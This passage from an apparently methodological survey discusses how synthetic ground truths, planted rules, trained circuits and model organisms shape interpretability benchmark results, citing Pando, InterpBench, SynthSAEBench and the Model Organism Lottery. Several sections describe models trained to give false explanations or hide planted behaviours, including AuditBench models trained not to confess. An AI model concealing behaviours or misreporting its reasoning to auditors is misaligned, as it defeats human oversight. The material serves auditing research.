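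The designer should fix the list of seeds before the first run and report all of them. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds, the best of five will be about 4.7 points above the average by luck alone, and the best of ten about 6.2. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) requires reporting over several seeds in its evaluation protocol, to avoid mistaking a favourable initialisation for a better architecture.

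Leaving out networks that never learned the decoy is different, because they can't be used to test whether a method finds it. Zhou and colleagues left out such networks in their work with bird photographs. The designer should set the exclusion rule in advance, base it on accuracy or measured reliance and never on the attribution scores, and report how many networks it removed.

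## Planting rules and behaviours in language models

A planted signal in a language model doesn't have to appear in the input, as a patch or a made-up word does. A designer can train the model to follow a hidden decision rule, make chosen components carry out a task, or imitate a model's internal activity using known directions. Each option has its own ground truth and adds a design choice that image decoys don't involve:

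| What the designer plants | Ground truth | Added choice |
|---|---|---|
| A decision rule | The parts of the input that the rule uses | Whether the model can state the rule when asked |
| A circuit, meaning a set of components that together perform a task | The components that belong to it | How to stop other components from helping |
| Internal directions | The directions, and when each one is active | How closely the artificial activity resembles a real model's |

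### When the model can explain itself

Suppose a designer trains a model to recommend a car only if it has a leather interior. An investigator, usually another language model, must then work out the rule using an interpretability tool. If the investigator can also question the trained model, the model may answer that it looks for leather. The investigator will then identify the rule correctly, and the benchmark will credit the tool even if the tool's output was useless. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

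They prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the examples of the model's decisions that the investigator has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that anyone could reach with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

I is the information the tool's output adds about the decision for someone who already has everything else. If the tool only repeats what the model would output, I is 0 and the tool can't improve the best accuracy. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The gain is guaranteed to be at least 0 only for a perfect investigator, because a long, confusing output may distract a real one and lower its accuracy.

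### How Pando works

Pando avoids the confounder by controlling what the model has learned to say about itself and by giving every investigator the same examples. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a decision tree that uses one to four of ten named fields. Five fields have two possible values, such as leather or cloth, and five are whole numbers, such as a price.
2. Fine-tune Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on 100,000 examples that follow the tree. Keep the model if it gets more than 95% of new examples right, and otherwise retrain it with another seed.
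3. Take 100 inputs and reveal the model's decisions on ten of them, chosen at random.
4. Give these ten examples to GPT-5.1, with or without the output of one tool, and have it write down the rule.
5. Have GPT-4.1 apply the written rule to the other 90 inputs, and count how often it predicts the model's decision.

The decisions concern buying a car, choosing a film, or judging whether a request violates a policy. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of topic, number of fields and explanation condition, which makes 720, and several hundred more for robustness checks. There are three explanation conditions:

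- **No explanation:** the model learns to answer only yes or no.
- **Faithful explanation:** it learns to add the true reason, such as "because oversight = Low and risk > 70".
- **False explanation:** it learns to give the right answer with a reason taken from a second tree, the distractor rule, which shares no fields with the real one.

To get an explanation, Zhong and colleagues give the model its own answer followed by "because" and let it continue for ten tokens. Only one investigator sees these continuations. The investigators with tools do not, so nothing the model says about itself can improve their scores. The tools are:

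- the gradient of the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, with L2 used to combine the embedding dimensions and the scores then added up over the words of each field
- RelP (relevance patching), which modifies the gradient calculation to produce relevance scores
- the logit lens, which treats each intermediate layer as if it were the last and lists the words it would predict
- a comparison of the activity at each token with the input embeddings
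- features from a sparse autoencoder, with descriptions in words
- circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence one another

### What the tools added

The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly. Each figure is an average over 240 models, with a 90% confidence interval of about two points on either side.

| Information used | No explanation | Faithful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
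| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Examples and embedding comparison | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Examples and autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
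| Ten examples, vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

RelP raised accuracy by 3.7 to 6.4 points compared with the examples alone, and the plain gradient raised it by 2.6 to 2.9 points. The other tools made little difference, and circuit tracing lowered accuracy by about two points in the first two conditions. Zhong and colleagues also tried four other ways of presenting autoencoder features, without success.

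Asking the model worked best when its explanations were faithful, but was slightly worse than not asking when they were false. A benchmark that used only faithful models and let every investigator question them could therefore have given a tool that contributed nothing a score above 80%. Pando's results don't show whether RelP would add anything to a faithful explanation, because no investigator in the table has both a tool and the model's explanation.

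The gains look smaller beside the last row of the table, which comes from a program that samples many decision trees, keeps those that agree with the ten examples, and takes a majority vote. The program uses no information from inside the model, but it did about as well as the gradient, and RelP beat it by only 0.2 points in the false condition. The proven limit compares a tool with the best possible use of the examples, which GPT-5.1 evidently does not achieve. Part of RelP's gain may therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 search for a rule that the examples already supported. However, the program is built on the fact that the rule is a decision tree, which a real auditor would not know.

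RelP has a clearer lead in finding the right fields. In the no-explanation condition, its F1 score for the fields named in the written rule was 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the voting program and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 with examples alone. With four-field rules, RelP led GPT-5.1 with examples alone by 22.7 points on fields but by only 3.6 on accuracy. A four-field tree has 16 endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them, so even an investigator who knows the right fields has to guess much of the rule. With only three examples, where a hint about the fields helps more, RelP's lead in accuracy was about ten points in the no-explanation and false conditions.

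To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into a score for every field and measured what made the scores vary. For the logit lens, the field's identity explained 47% of the variation, and whether the field was in the planted rule explained only 2%. The lens would give "price" much the same score whatever rule the model had learned, much as several methods highlighted a watermark whether or not it was informative. For RelP, the field's identity explained 3% of the variation and whether it was in the rule explained 56%. This analysis covers only the two-valued fields in the car task, and the researchers had to decide how to convert each output into scores, which is harder for a list of predicted words than for a gradient.

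### Where another designer might have chosen differently

Zhong and colleagues give reasons for their main decisions. They trained the rule into the model's weights because a tool could otherwise find it by reading the prompt. They fixed the number of examples because investigators in earlier benchmarks, such as AuditBench, could question the model without limit. Other competent designers might still have departed from Pando in several ways:

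- **Choosing the examples.** A real auditor picks which inputs to try. Someone who changes one field at a time can discover which fields matter without any tool, so RelP's lead might shrink. Zhong and colleagues name this kind of querying as a next step.
- **Naming the fields.** Every field has its own words in the input, so adding up a gradient over those words is easy. A rule about something the text only implies, such as whether a customer sounds impatient, would offer no such words.
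- **Adapting the tools.** The autoencoders and the circuit tracer came from the original Gemma model, before it learned any rule. Retraining them on the fine-tuned models might have helped, although training on the task's data would also have passed on information from far more than ten examples.
- **Writing the false explanation.** The distractor rule shares no fields with the real one. A partly true explanation would have been a subtler lie, and the investigator who read it might have done better.
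- **Checking that every field matters.** The researchers balanced the numbers of yes and no answers. Balance alone would still admit a two-field tree that answers yes on both branches of one side and no on both branches of the other, so that the second field never changes the answer. A tool that correctly ignored this field would lose points.

The format of the training text also affected the results. The main models learned from about 1,000 differently worded templates. Zhong and colleagues trained further models on a single prose format or on plain lists of field names and values. These are the accuracies for the car task with no explanation:

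| Training text | Examples only | Gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied templates | 74.4 | 76.8 | 80.7 |
| One prose format | 74.2 | 74.7 | 76.4 |
| Names and values | 71.6 | 77.9 | 76.8 |

Both gradient methods beat the examples alone every time, which supports the main finding. But RelP's lead fell from 6.3 points to 2.2 with the single prose format, and the plain gradient overtook RelP with names and values. Each figure is based on 80 models and has an interval of about four points on either side, so chance may explain some of these changes.

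### Training a transformer to use a known circuit

Pando's ground truth covers which fields the model uses but not which internal components use them. Circuit researchers have often tested their tools on circuits that others found by hand, which may be incomplete. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences with the right person's name. Some components outside the circuit affected the output more than some inside it. Changing the activity of one layer outside the circuit altered the answer 99.9% of the time. The circuit left out this layer because the original study had not examined it.

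Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, removes this doubt by translating a short program into the weights of a transformer. Like the hand-set image network described earlier, the resulting transformer is known exactly but is unrealistic. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and it never stores several features in overlapping directions, though real networks appear to.

Gupta and colleagues instead train an ordinary transformer to follow the same program. They first assign each step of the program to a component, such as an attention head. Then they use interchange interventions: they run the model on one input, but replace a component's activity with its activity on another input. Training combines three goals:

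1. Without any replacement, the model should give the correct output.
2. After a replacement in a circuit component, the output should match what the program would give after the same replacement in the corresponding step.
3. After a replacement in any other component, the output should stay the same.

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, had only the first two goals. A small example shows why the third is necessary. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the model adds up three components:

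A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x

Only A belongs to the circuit. B and C cancel each other, so the output is always right. For x = 1, the output is 5. If A takes its value from x = 4, the output becomes 14, as the program requires. But if B alone takes its value from x = 4, the output becomes 5 + 3 = 8, so B affects the output although it is outside the circuit. The earlier method would miss this effect because it never replaces B, but the third goal penalises it.

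InterpBench contains 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit. In the 16 Tracr-based models that Gupta and colleagues tested most closely, replacing any component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of the outputs, and usually none.

Setting the typical component outside the circuit to zero, by contrast, changed 75% of the outputs in one model. Training allows such a component to contribute a constant, which remains when the replacement activity comes from another input but disappears when the activity is set to zero. Whether the component belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the replacement value, just as results for deleted pixels do. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers already consider replacement with zero unreliable.

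### How realistic are the trained circuits?

Gupta and colleagues give two main arguments that their models are realistic. In the task they used for illustration, the model's weights are distributed much more like a normally trained transformer's than Tracr's are. Their models also respond more like normal ones to ACDC, a tool that removes connections one at a time and discards those with little effect. The researchers removed every component that ACDC rejected, at various thresholds, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across 11 tasks, the results for their models correlated better with those for normal transformers than Tracr's did.

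Neither argument shows that the models compute their answers the way a normal model does. Two networks can have similar weight distributions and work quite differently. Models from the earlier training method matched normal ones slightly better on the ACDC test, even though their circuits were wrong.

The training may also have affected the comparison of tools. ACDC found the planted connections significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to keep. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they trained the models until these met all three goals perfectly. If so, the training put subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching at a disadvantage. A version of edge attribution patching with integrated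 gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, perhaps because it depends less on the gradient at a single point. ACDC may also have had an advantage, since it tests components by intervening on them and the training uses interventions to define the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis and argue that a tool that fails on such small models won't give faithful results on large ones. That follows only if the small models are easier for the tool in every way that matters. Unusually small gradients may make them harder for gradient-based tools, so a failure by such a tool is weaker evidence than they suggest.

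### Planting directions for sparse autoencoders

To break a model's internal activity into features, a sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations a, computes a longer list of numbers f, called latents, and rebuilds the activations from them:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are weights, the b's are constants, and σ sets most latents to zero. Training makes the reconstruction â as close to a as possible while keeping few latents active. Researchers hope that each latent then corresponds to one meaningful feature. They can't check this directly in a real language model, because nobody knows its true features.

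Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replace the language model with a generator of artificial activations:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

Each d is a planted direction, c is its strength (zero when the feature is inactive), and b is a constant. There are 16,384 directions in a space of only 768 dimensions, so they must overlap. On average, 34 features are active at once. A few features are common, but most are rare. About two thirds belong to family trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and two features with the same parent can't be active together.

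Knowing the planted directions makes two scores possible. MCC pairs each latent with a different planted direction and averages how closely the pairs align. F1 measures how well each latent's activity predicts the activity of its best-matching feature. The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, fewer than the planted features, because autoencoders for real language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

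Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of autoencoder, with five seeds at each level of sparsity. The Matching Pursuit type, which picks latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on MCC and F1. When the planted directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved while both feature scores fell, so it apparently exploited the overlap without finding the features. The Matryoshka type, which has to reconstruct the activations from several nested subsets of its latents, found the features best but reconstructed poorly, so a benchmark that scored only reconstruction would have ranked it below Matching Pursuit.

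The best autoencoder reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information.

### Assumptions in the synthetic data

The generator assumes that every feature is a straight direction and that active features simply add up, but researchers have found features in real models that don't fit this description. The designers also had to choose the number of features, how much they overlap, how often they are active together and how deep the family trees go, without knowing the real values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include.

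The researchers defend the benchmark as a best case because it relies on the same assumption of straight directions as autoencoders do. They argue that an autoencoder that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. The family trees and overlaps are less favourable, however, and a failure they cause would carry over only if real models have similar structure. Better evidence is that the benchmark reproduces patterns found in real language models, where Matryoshka autoencoders do well on feature tests despite poor reconstruction and Matching Pursuit shows the reverse. The overall pattern also persisted when the researchers changed the strength of the correlations, the depth of the trees and several other settings.

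### Using planted features to test other benchmarks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), the same synthetic data serve to test the tests themselves. The study examines six metrics from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing autoencoders on real language models. Three of them can run on synthetic activations:

- **Sparse probing** trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept from a few latents.
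- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents most important for one concept and checks that classifiers for related concepts still work.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, then switches off the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the synthetic data and measured how well each metric's ranking agreed with the ranking by MCC. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. The three columns use more and more latents (1, 4 and 16 for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for the other two):

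| Metric | Few | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features the autoencoder has no room for | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing passed, but with 16 latents almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99, so it is hard to tell good ones apart. TPP failed at its standard setting of 10. It also followed MCC more closely on the control features, which the autoencoders were too narrow to learn and which should have shown no relationship.

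SCR looks acceptable at its standard setting of 10 latents, but a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built from the planted directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to score worse. This may be because a good autoencoder stores the unwanted feature in very few latents, so switching off hundreds also damages the wanted feature.

Tests on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, gave more reasons to distrust TPP and SCR. With 500 latents, both scores fell as the autoencoders received more training. TPP was also very noisy. With 50 latents, it averaged 0.094 for one autoencoder, but two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Chanin recommends avoiding both metrics, and found that a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable metric overall.

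The synthetic test did not cover two metrics. One has a language model describe each latent in words, and the other, RAVEL, changes facts about named things in a real model's output. Artificial directions have no meaning in words, so planted features can't be used to check whether either metric is valid.

Even reliable metrics were poor at detecting small differences. Chanin compared four Matryoshka variants, with three training seeds each, and could confidently tell them apart on only seven of 34 measurements. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which had favoured Matching Pursuit on the synthetic data.

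Whether SCR looks like a good metric depends on how the designer builds the synthetic data. When Chanin varied the generator within reasonable limits, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only one seed, so some of that range may be noise. But a designer who had built only the most favourable variant would probably have recommended SCR.

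## Building the decoys more than once

The most direct way to test how much a benchmark's result depends on its designer is to plant the same signal in several ways that a competent designer could defend. If the attribution methods keep their ranking across these versions, the result probably doesn't depend on one person's choices.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by checking every pair of methods:

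τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (number of pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose four methods rank A, B, C, D on one version of a decoy and B, A, D, C on another. Of the six pairs of methods, the rankings disagree on two (A and B, C and D) and agree on the other four, so τ = (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

With only four methods, 0.33 is weak evidence of agreement. Nine of the 24 possible orders agree with A, B, C, D at least this well, so a random order would do so 37.5% of the time. Even a perfect match would happen by chance 1 time in 24.

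Tau also treats all pairs alike. In a ranking of four methods, swapping the top two or the bottom two gives the same tau, 0.67, but only the first swap changes the winner. Two methods may also swap places because they are almost tied. A designer should therefore also report how often the winner stays the same and how many swaps are larger than the variation between seeds.

### The Model Organism Lottery

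Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built the same model organisms in several ways. They planted three harmless behaviours in small language models:

- **Cake facts:** the model gives false advice about baking cakes, such as using frozen butter or a 450°F oven.
- **Italian food:** the model favours Italian dishes when the conversation is about food.
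- **Submarines:** the model brings up submarines when the conversation is about military matters.

The researchers planted each behaviour with three kinds of training. Preference training (DPO) shows the model pairs of replies and teaches it to favour the one with the behaviour. Transcript training has it imitate conversations that contain the behaviour. Document training uses invented articles, advertisements and CVs that express the behaviour indirectly. They applied each kind after the model's ordinary training, once alone and once with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in, for a total of six techniques.

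The seventh technique, integrated training, puts the behaviour into the model's original preference training rather than adding it in a separate step. It affects less than 2.5% of about 378,000 preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues consider this closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise naturally. The technique requires access to the original training data, so they mainly used OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model with public training data. They also used Google's Gemma-3-1B, for a total of 54 models.

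A model that shows a behaviour more often may be easier to investigate, whatever the training technique. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until each behaviour appeared about equally often under every technique. On prompts that should trigger the behaviour, OLMo gave the false cake facts in 23–31% of replies, favoured Italian food in 9–15%, and mentioned submarines in 75–81%, compared with 21% for submarines in the unmodified model. The researchers also checked that the behaviours rarely appeared elsewhere, and that a language model acting as investigator couldn't guess them from replies to unrelated prompts. Two submarine models trained on documents failed the last check, so the researchers left them out of the main results.

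They then tested four interpretability tools. They ran sparse autoencoders only on Gemma models with the Italian-food or submarine behaviour, and tested the other three tools on all three behaviours. In the main tests, every tool worked on the difference in internal activity between the trained model and an earlier version of it. For steering and the logit lens, this difference came from 10,000 general conversations, which the researchers didn't filter for content related to the behaviour. The other prompts in the main tests were unrelated to it. The table shows how each tool works and how the researchers scored it:

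| Tool | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A second language model describes the difference in words | How often an investigator identifies the behaviour from the descriptions |
| Steering | Adds the average difference to the model's activity while it writes | Grade from 1 to 5 for an investigator's guess |
| Logit lens | Converts the difference into likely words | Total probability of words related to the behaviour |
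| Sparse autoencoder | Breaks the activity into features with descriptions | Share of features related to the behaviour |

### How much the results varied

For the same behaviour and tool, the easiest model to interpret scored between 1.2 and 20.4 times as high as the hardest. This range leaves out scores below a noise floor, which the researchers estimated by having judges look for one behaviour in models trained on another. The training techniques mostly ranked differently from one behaviour to the next.

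Integrated training came last or second to last for every behaviour, on both base models, with both the activation oracle and steering. The one exception was with the logit lens, where it came first for Italian food. But that score (0.024) comes from a layer where the Italian-food results don't rise above the noise floor, so it is weak evidence against the pattern.

Other choices also mattered:

- **Unrelated data:** adding it lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in four comparisons and raised it in two. Earlier research had found that it reliably made behaviours harder to detect.
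- **Source of the data:** when the researchers rebuilt the submarine models with fully synthetic data, the activation oracle, steering and the logit lens all scored lower on every technique they tried. The gaps varied widely, and the techniques changed order.
- **Base model:** OLMo and Gemma ranked the techniques similarly in two of four comparisons and very differently in the other two.
- **Earlier version for comparison:** the activation oracle did about equally well on all the Italian-food techniques without one, but very unequally with one.

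The layer that a tool reads can matter as much as the training. OLMo has 16 layers, numbered from 0. These are the logit lens scores for the submarine models in the last two:

| Training technique | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference, mixed | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference, unmixed | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.003 | 0.687 |

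Four of the ten pairs of techniques are in the same order at both layers, so τ is (4 − 6)/10, or −0.2. Unmixed transcripts move from last place to first. Since the published comparison uses each model's best layer, a designer who had trained only on unmixed transcripts would have reported that words related to submarines get 69% of the probability, while one who had used integrated training would have reported 3%.

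Retraining the cake models with the data in two other orders changed the scores very little. This suggests that chance doesn't explain the differences between techniques. However, the cake facts were generally the hardest behaviour to detect, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The researchers lacked the computing resources to repeat the test for the other behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, also found that audit success depends greatly on how the models are trained. Their 56 models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, which the models don't admit to when asked. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and better training against confessing made audits harder still. Unlike Szablewski and colleagues, they didn't match the strength of the behaviours, so the models that were easier to audit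 may have shown theirs more often. In Szablewski and colleagues' matched models, the logit lens scored models trained on documents far higher than models trained on transcripts for the cake facts (0.021–0.024 against less than 0.001), but not for Italian food.

### What the lottery shows despite its limits

Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a tool's result on one model organism poorly predicts its result on another. Their evidence is strong for the models they built, because a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute a general claim that results carry over. It is weaker evidence of how large the differences would be in a model hundreds of times bigger, or for a behaviour such as deception, which they chose not to plant. But many benchmarks also use small models, such as Pando's, which have only about two billion parameters.

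The study doesn't directly show whether the ranking of tools stays the same when the design changes. The tools' scores were accuracies, grades from 1 to 5 or probabilities, which have no common scale, so the researchers compared training techniques for each tool instead of comparing the tools with one another. To rank the tools, they would have had to score all four in the same way, for example by giving each tool's output to the same investigator and counting correct guesses.

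It is also hard to say which part of a technique made the difference. To match the behaviours' strength, the researchers gave each technique its own learning rate and amount of data. For Italian food in OLMo, integrated training used 378,301 examples, while unmixed documents used 224 at ten times the learning rate. Training on fewer examples at a higher learning rate might leave a more visible trace whatever the type of data. The three behaviours also had different data sources: invented pairs for the cake facts, rewritten replies from the original data for Italian food, and rewritten replies from another dataset for submarines. Some of the differences between behaviours may therefore come from their sources. This matters less for someone choosing how to build a benchmark, because another designer would probably also change several of these things at once.

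Even models that show a behaviour equally often may show it differently. One might mention a submarine in passing while another devotes half the reply to it. In a later version of the paper, the researchers investigate this by training each base model to imitate the replies of models built on the other. All 96 of these "students" learned from transcripts, so they could inherit a teacher's behaviour but not its training technique. Six of the teachers had no special training and simply followed a written instruction. The activation oracle did especially well on their students, even though the researchers had matched how often the behaviour appeared. This suggests that the replies themselves differed, but some of these students also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary replies, which could explain the high scores.

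The later version also adds seven Gemma models trained on the cake facts, bringing the main set to 61. It drops sparse autoencoders from the main results, so the main conclusions rest on three tools. On unrelated prompts, only one of the 12 models tested with sparse autoencoders scored above the noise floor (0.062 against 0.057).

The summary of the results has also changed. The conference abstract by Szablewski and colleagues begins by reporting that current tools are less capable than earlier work suggested. The abstract of the full paper omits this from its list of findings and adds that integrated training often produces models that are harder to interpret. The new emphasis fits the evidence better, because the researchers asked the activation oracle only general questions and gave it no prompts related to the behaviour. That is a harder test than the one its inventors used, so a lower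 score doesn't show that the earlier results were wrong.

### Retraining different layers of BERT

Feature attribution has a similar problem, even when the text and the ground truth stay the same. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". A network has to tell the versions apart, and the ground truth is the set of altered words. In a harder dataset, only the words for the sentence's subject change, so "Aunt" stays the same.

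They adapted BERT to the task in four ways:

| What they trained | Accuracy, all gendered words changed | Accuracy, subject only |
|---|---|---|
| Final classification layer only | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| Final layer and new embeddings | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Final layer and existing embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Final layer, existing embeddings and attention layers | 99.7% | 98.8% |

When all gendered words changed, the four networks were almost equally accurate. But the attribution methods put a larger share of their scores on the altered words in the two networks where the embeddings had been trained and the attention layers had not. Wilming and colleagues explain the lower scores in the other two by gender stereotypes left over from BERT's original training. This may be part of the reason, but the most retrained network also had its embeddings adjusted and still scored lower. Another possibility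 is that a network with fixed attention layers has to learn the task mainly by changing the embeddings of the gendered words, and the attribution methods compute their scores at the embeddings. In either case, the ground truth is based on association, so a low score could accurately describe a network that also uses other words.

The winning method also changed with the network. Integrated gradients did best on all the BERT networks, but input times gradient did best on a small network with one attention layer that Wilming and colleagues trained from scratch. The small network differs from BERT in both size and training, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference changed the winner. Still, a designer who tested only BERT networks would have recommended a different method from one who tested only the small network.

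### When the designer also invented the method

Katakam tested his own attribution method, AGOP-IxG, on three kinds of synthetic table that he designed himself. The method starts by averaging how the network's gradients behave over the n training examples:

M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, written as a column. The method then discards the weakest directions in M, multiplies the gradient for a new example by what remains, and multiplies each entry of the result by that feature's distance from its average. Suppose the gradient for an example is (1, 1), and M has 4 for the first feature, 0.1 for the second, and zeros elsewhere. The new gradient is (4, 0.1). If both features are equally far from their averages, the second feature's share of the attribution falls from 50% to 2.4%.

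This step helps if the second feature is noise. All three of Katakam's tables have 20 columns. The first five or six determine the label in every row and the rest are noise, so a feature that matters little on average never matters much in any single row. In a table where some columns matter only for a few people, the same step could hide the reason for an individual decision.

| Table | Best rank correlation with the ground truth | Best precision among the top features | Least attribution to noise columns |
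|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | AGOP-IxG 0.707, LIME 0.696 | LIME 0.915, AGOP-IxG 0.895 | AGOP-IxG 0.066, SHAP 0.160 |
| Sparse, non-linear | AGOP-IxG 0.516, SHAP 0.511 | SHAP 0.515, AGOP-IxG 0.514 | AGOP-IxG 0.244, SHAP 0.409 |
| Interactions | AGOP-IxG 0.534, SHAP 0.466 | AGOP-IxG 0.521, SHAP 0.478 | AGOP-IxG 0.402, SHAP 0.496 |

Each cell gives the best method and the runner-up, averaged over four full reruns. Of the ten pairs that the five methods form, seven have the same order on the linear and sparse tables, so the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is 0.4. The other three pairs all involve LIME, which drops from second place on the linear table to last on the sparse table.

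Katakam took the right answer from the formula that generated the labels, not from the network, which may partly explain the lead on noise columns. He had added random errors to the labels, yet on the two non-linear tables the network got 100% of its training labels right, compared with about 85% on new data. It must have memorised the errors, possibly by using the noise columns. If so, a method that gave those columns some attribution could have been describing the network correctly.

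Katakam also tested the methods on two real tables, where nobody knows the right attribution. He replaced the top-ranked columns with their averages, retrained the network, and measured how quickly its accuracy fell. AGOP-IxG came last of five on a table of incomes and third on one of credit-card defaults. The rankings on the two tables have a τ of −0.2, but the scores are so close that he rightly treats the methods as roughly equal.

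Dismissing the results because the same person made the method and the test would be unfair. An inventor knows which problem the method is meant to solve and has good reason to build a test for it. Katakam used default settings for the existing methods, published results that went against his own method, and concluded that no method is best everywhere. Such a test can show that a method works under stated conditions, and a failure of the inventor's own method is particularly convincing because the inventor had no reason to arrange it. But the test can't show how common those conditions are. The inventor may also choose favourable conditions without meaning to, since the same idea of what matters shapes both the method and the data. An independent designer could check for this by keeping the published code and changing only the tables, for example by letting different columns matter in different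 rows.

### A procedure for varying the design

Changing one choice at a time shows which choices matter, but it can miss a reversal. Suppose that method A leads method B by 10 points on a small black patch. Making the patch white costs A 6 points of its lead, and making it large costs 5:

| | Small patch | Large patch |
|---|---|---|
| Black patch | A leads by 10 | A leads by 5 |
| White patch | A leads by 4 | B leads by 1 |

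A designer who changed only the colour and then only the size would see A win all three tests. The reversal appears only when both change, even though each change has the same effect as before. The following procedure therefore does both:

1. **Write down the claim and the range of designs it covers.** For a watermark in photographs, the range might include several colours, sizes, positions and levels of transparency, along with different networks and training techniques.
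2. **Start from a standard design and change one choice at a time.** Run several seeds of each version, so that a change in the ranking isn't mistaken for noise.
3. **Change the choices together.** Six choices with two options each make 64 combinations. If that is too many, pick some at random.
4. **Check every version before scoring any method.** The network has to use the decoy about equally in each version, and each version needs its own controls. Otherwise a weaker decoy may look like a weaker method.
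5. **Have other people build some of the decoys.** One designer's versions tend to resemble one another. Give the outsiders the definition of the ground truth and the checks from step 4, but not the existing decoys or any results. At least one of them should expect the leading method to fail.
6. **Keep some decoys hidden from the methods' developers.** The 2024 competition that followed Casper and colleagues' study did this with the triggers of four new trojans. Repeated submissions can reveal a hidden decoy little by little, so the organisers should limit them and replace the decoys from time to time.
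7. **Publish a frozen version and a varied set.** The frozen version never changes, so that people can compare results from different years, ideally with a reference implementation of each method. The varied set is for claims about how well a method finds decoys in general.

The report should then give the average τ over all pairs of designs, the share of designs on which each method scores best, and the result for each design. The individual results matter most to someone with a particular use in mind. For example, a hospital worried about small tags in the corner of its X-rays can look up the designs most like those tags and ignore a poor score on colour casts.

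### Cost and the unlimited number of designs

Extra designs take time and computing power, but often less than people might expect. Further training of one of Szablewski and colleagues' models, after its ordinary training, took about half an hour on a single graphics processor, so the six techniques that work this way would take about three hours. Integrated training took around four hours on four faster processors. The whole project used about 254 processor-hours. Katakam's networks each trained in about a minute. Human work, such as writing new training data and checking that each decoy does what it should, is often the larger burden.

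A small team can also begin with the two designs most likely to produce different rankings, such as a black patch and a white one. If the ranking reverses consistently over several seeds, two designs are enough to show that a general claim about the winner is wrong. The team needs many designs only to claim that the ranking holds across them. A team that can build only one design can still publish a useful result by limiting its claim to that design.

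A more basic objection is that there is no end to the possible designs, so no test can cover them all. A random sample can still limit how often the ranking fails within a stated range. If method A beats method B in all n randomly chosen designs, the share of designs in that range where A doesn't win is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

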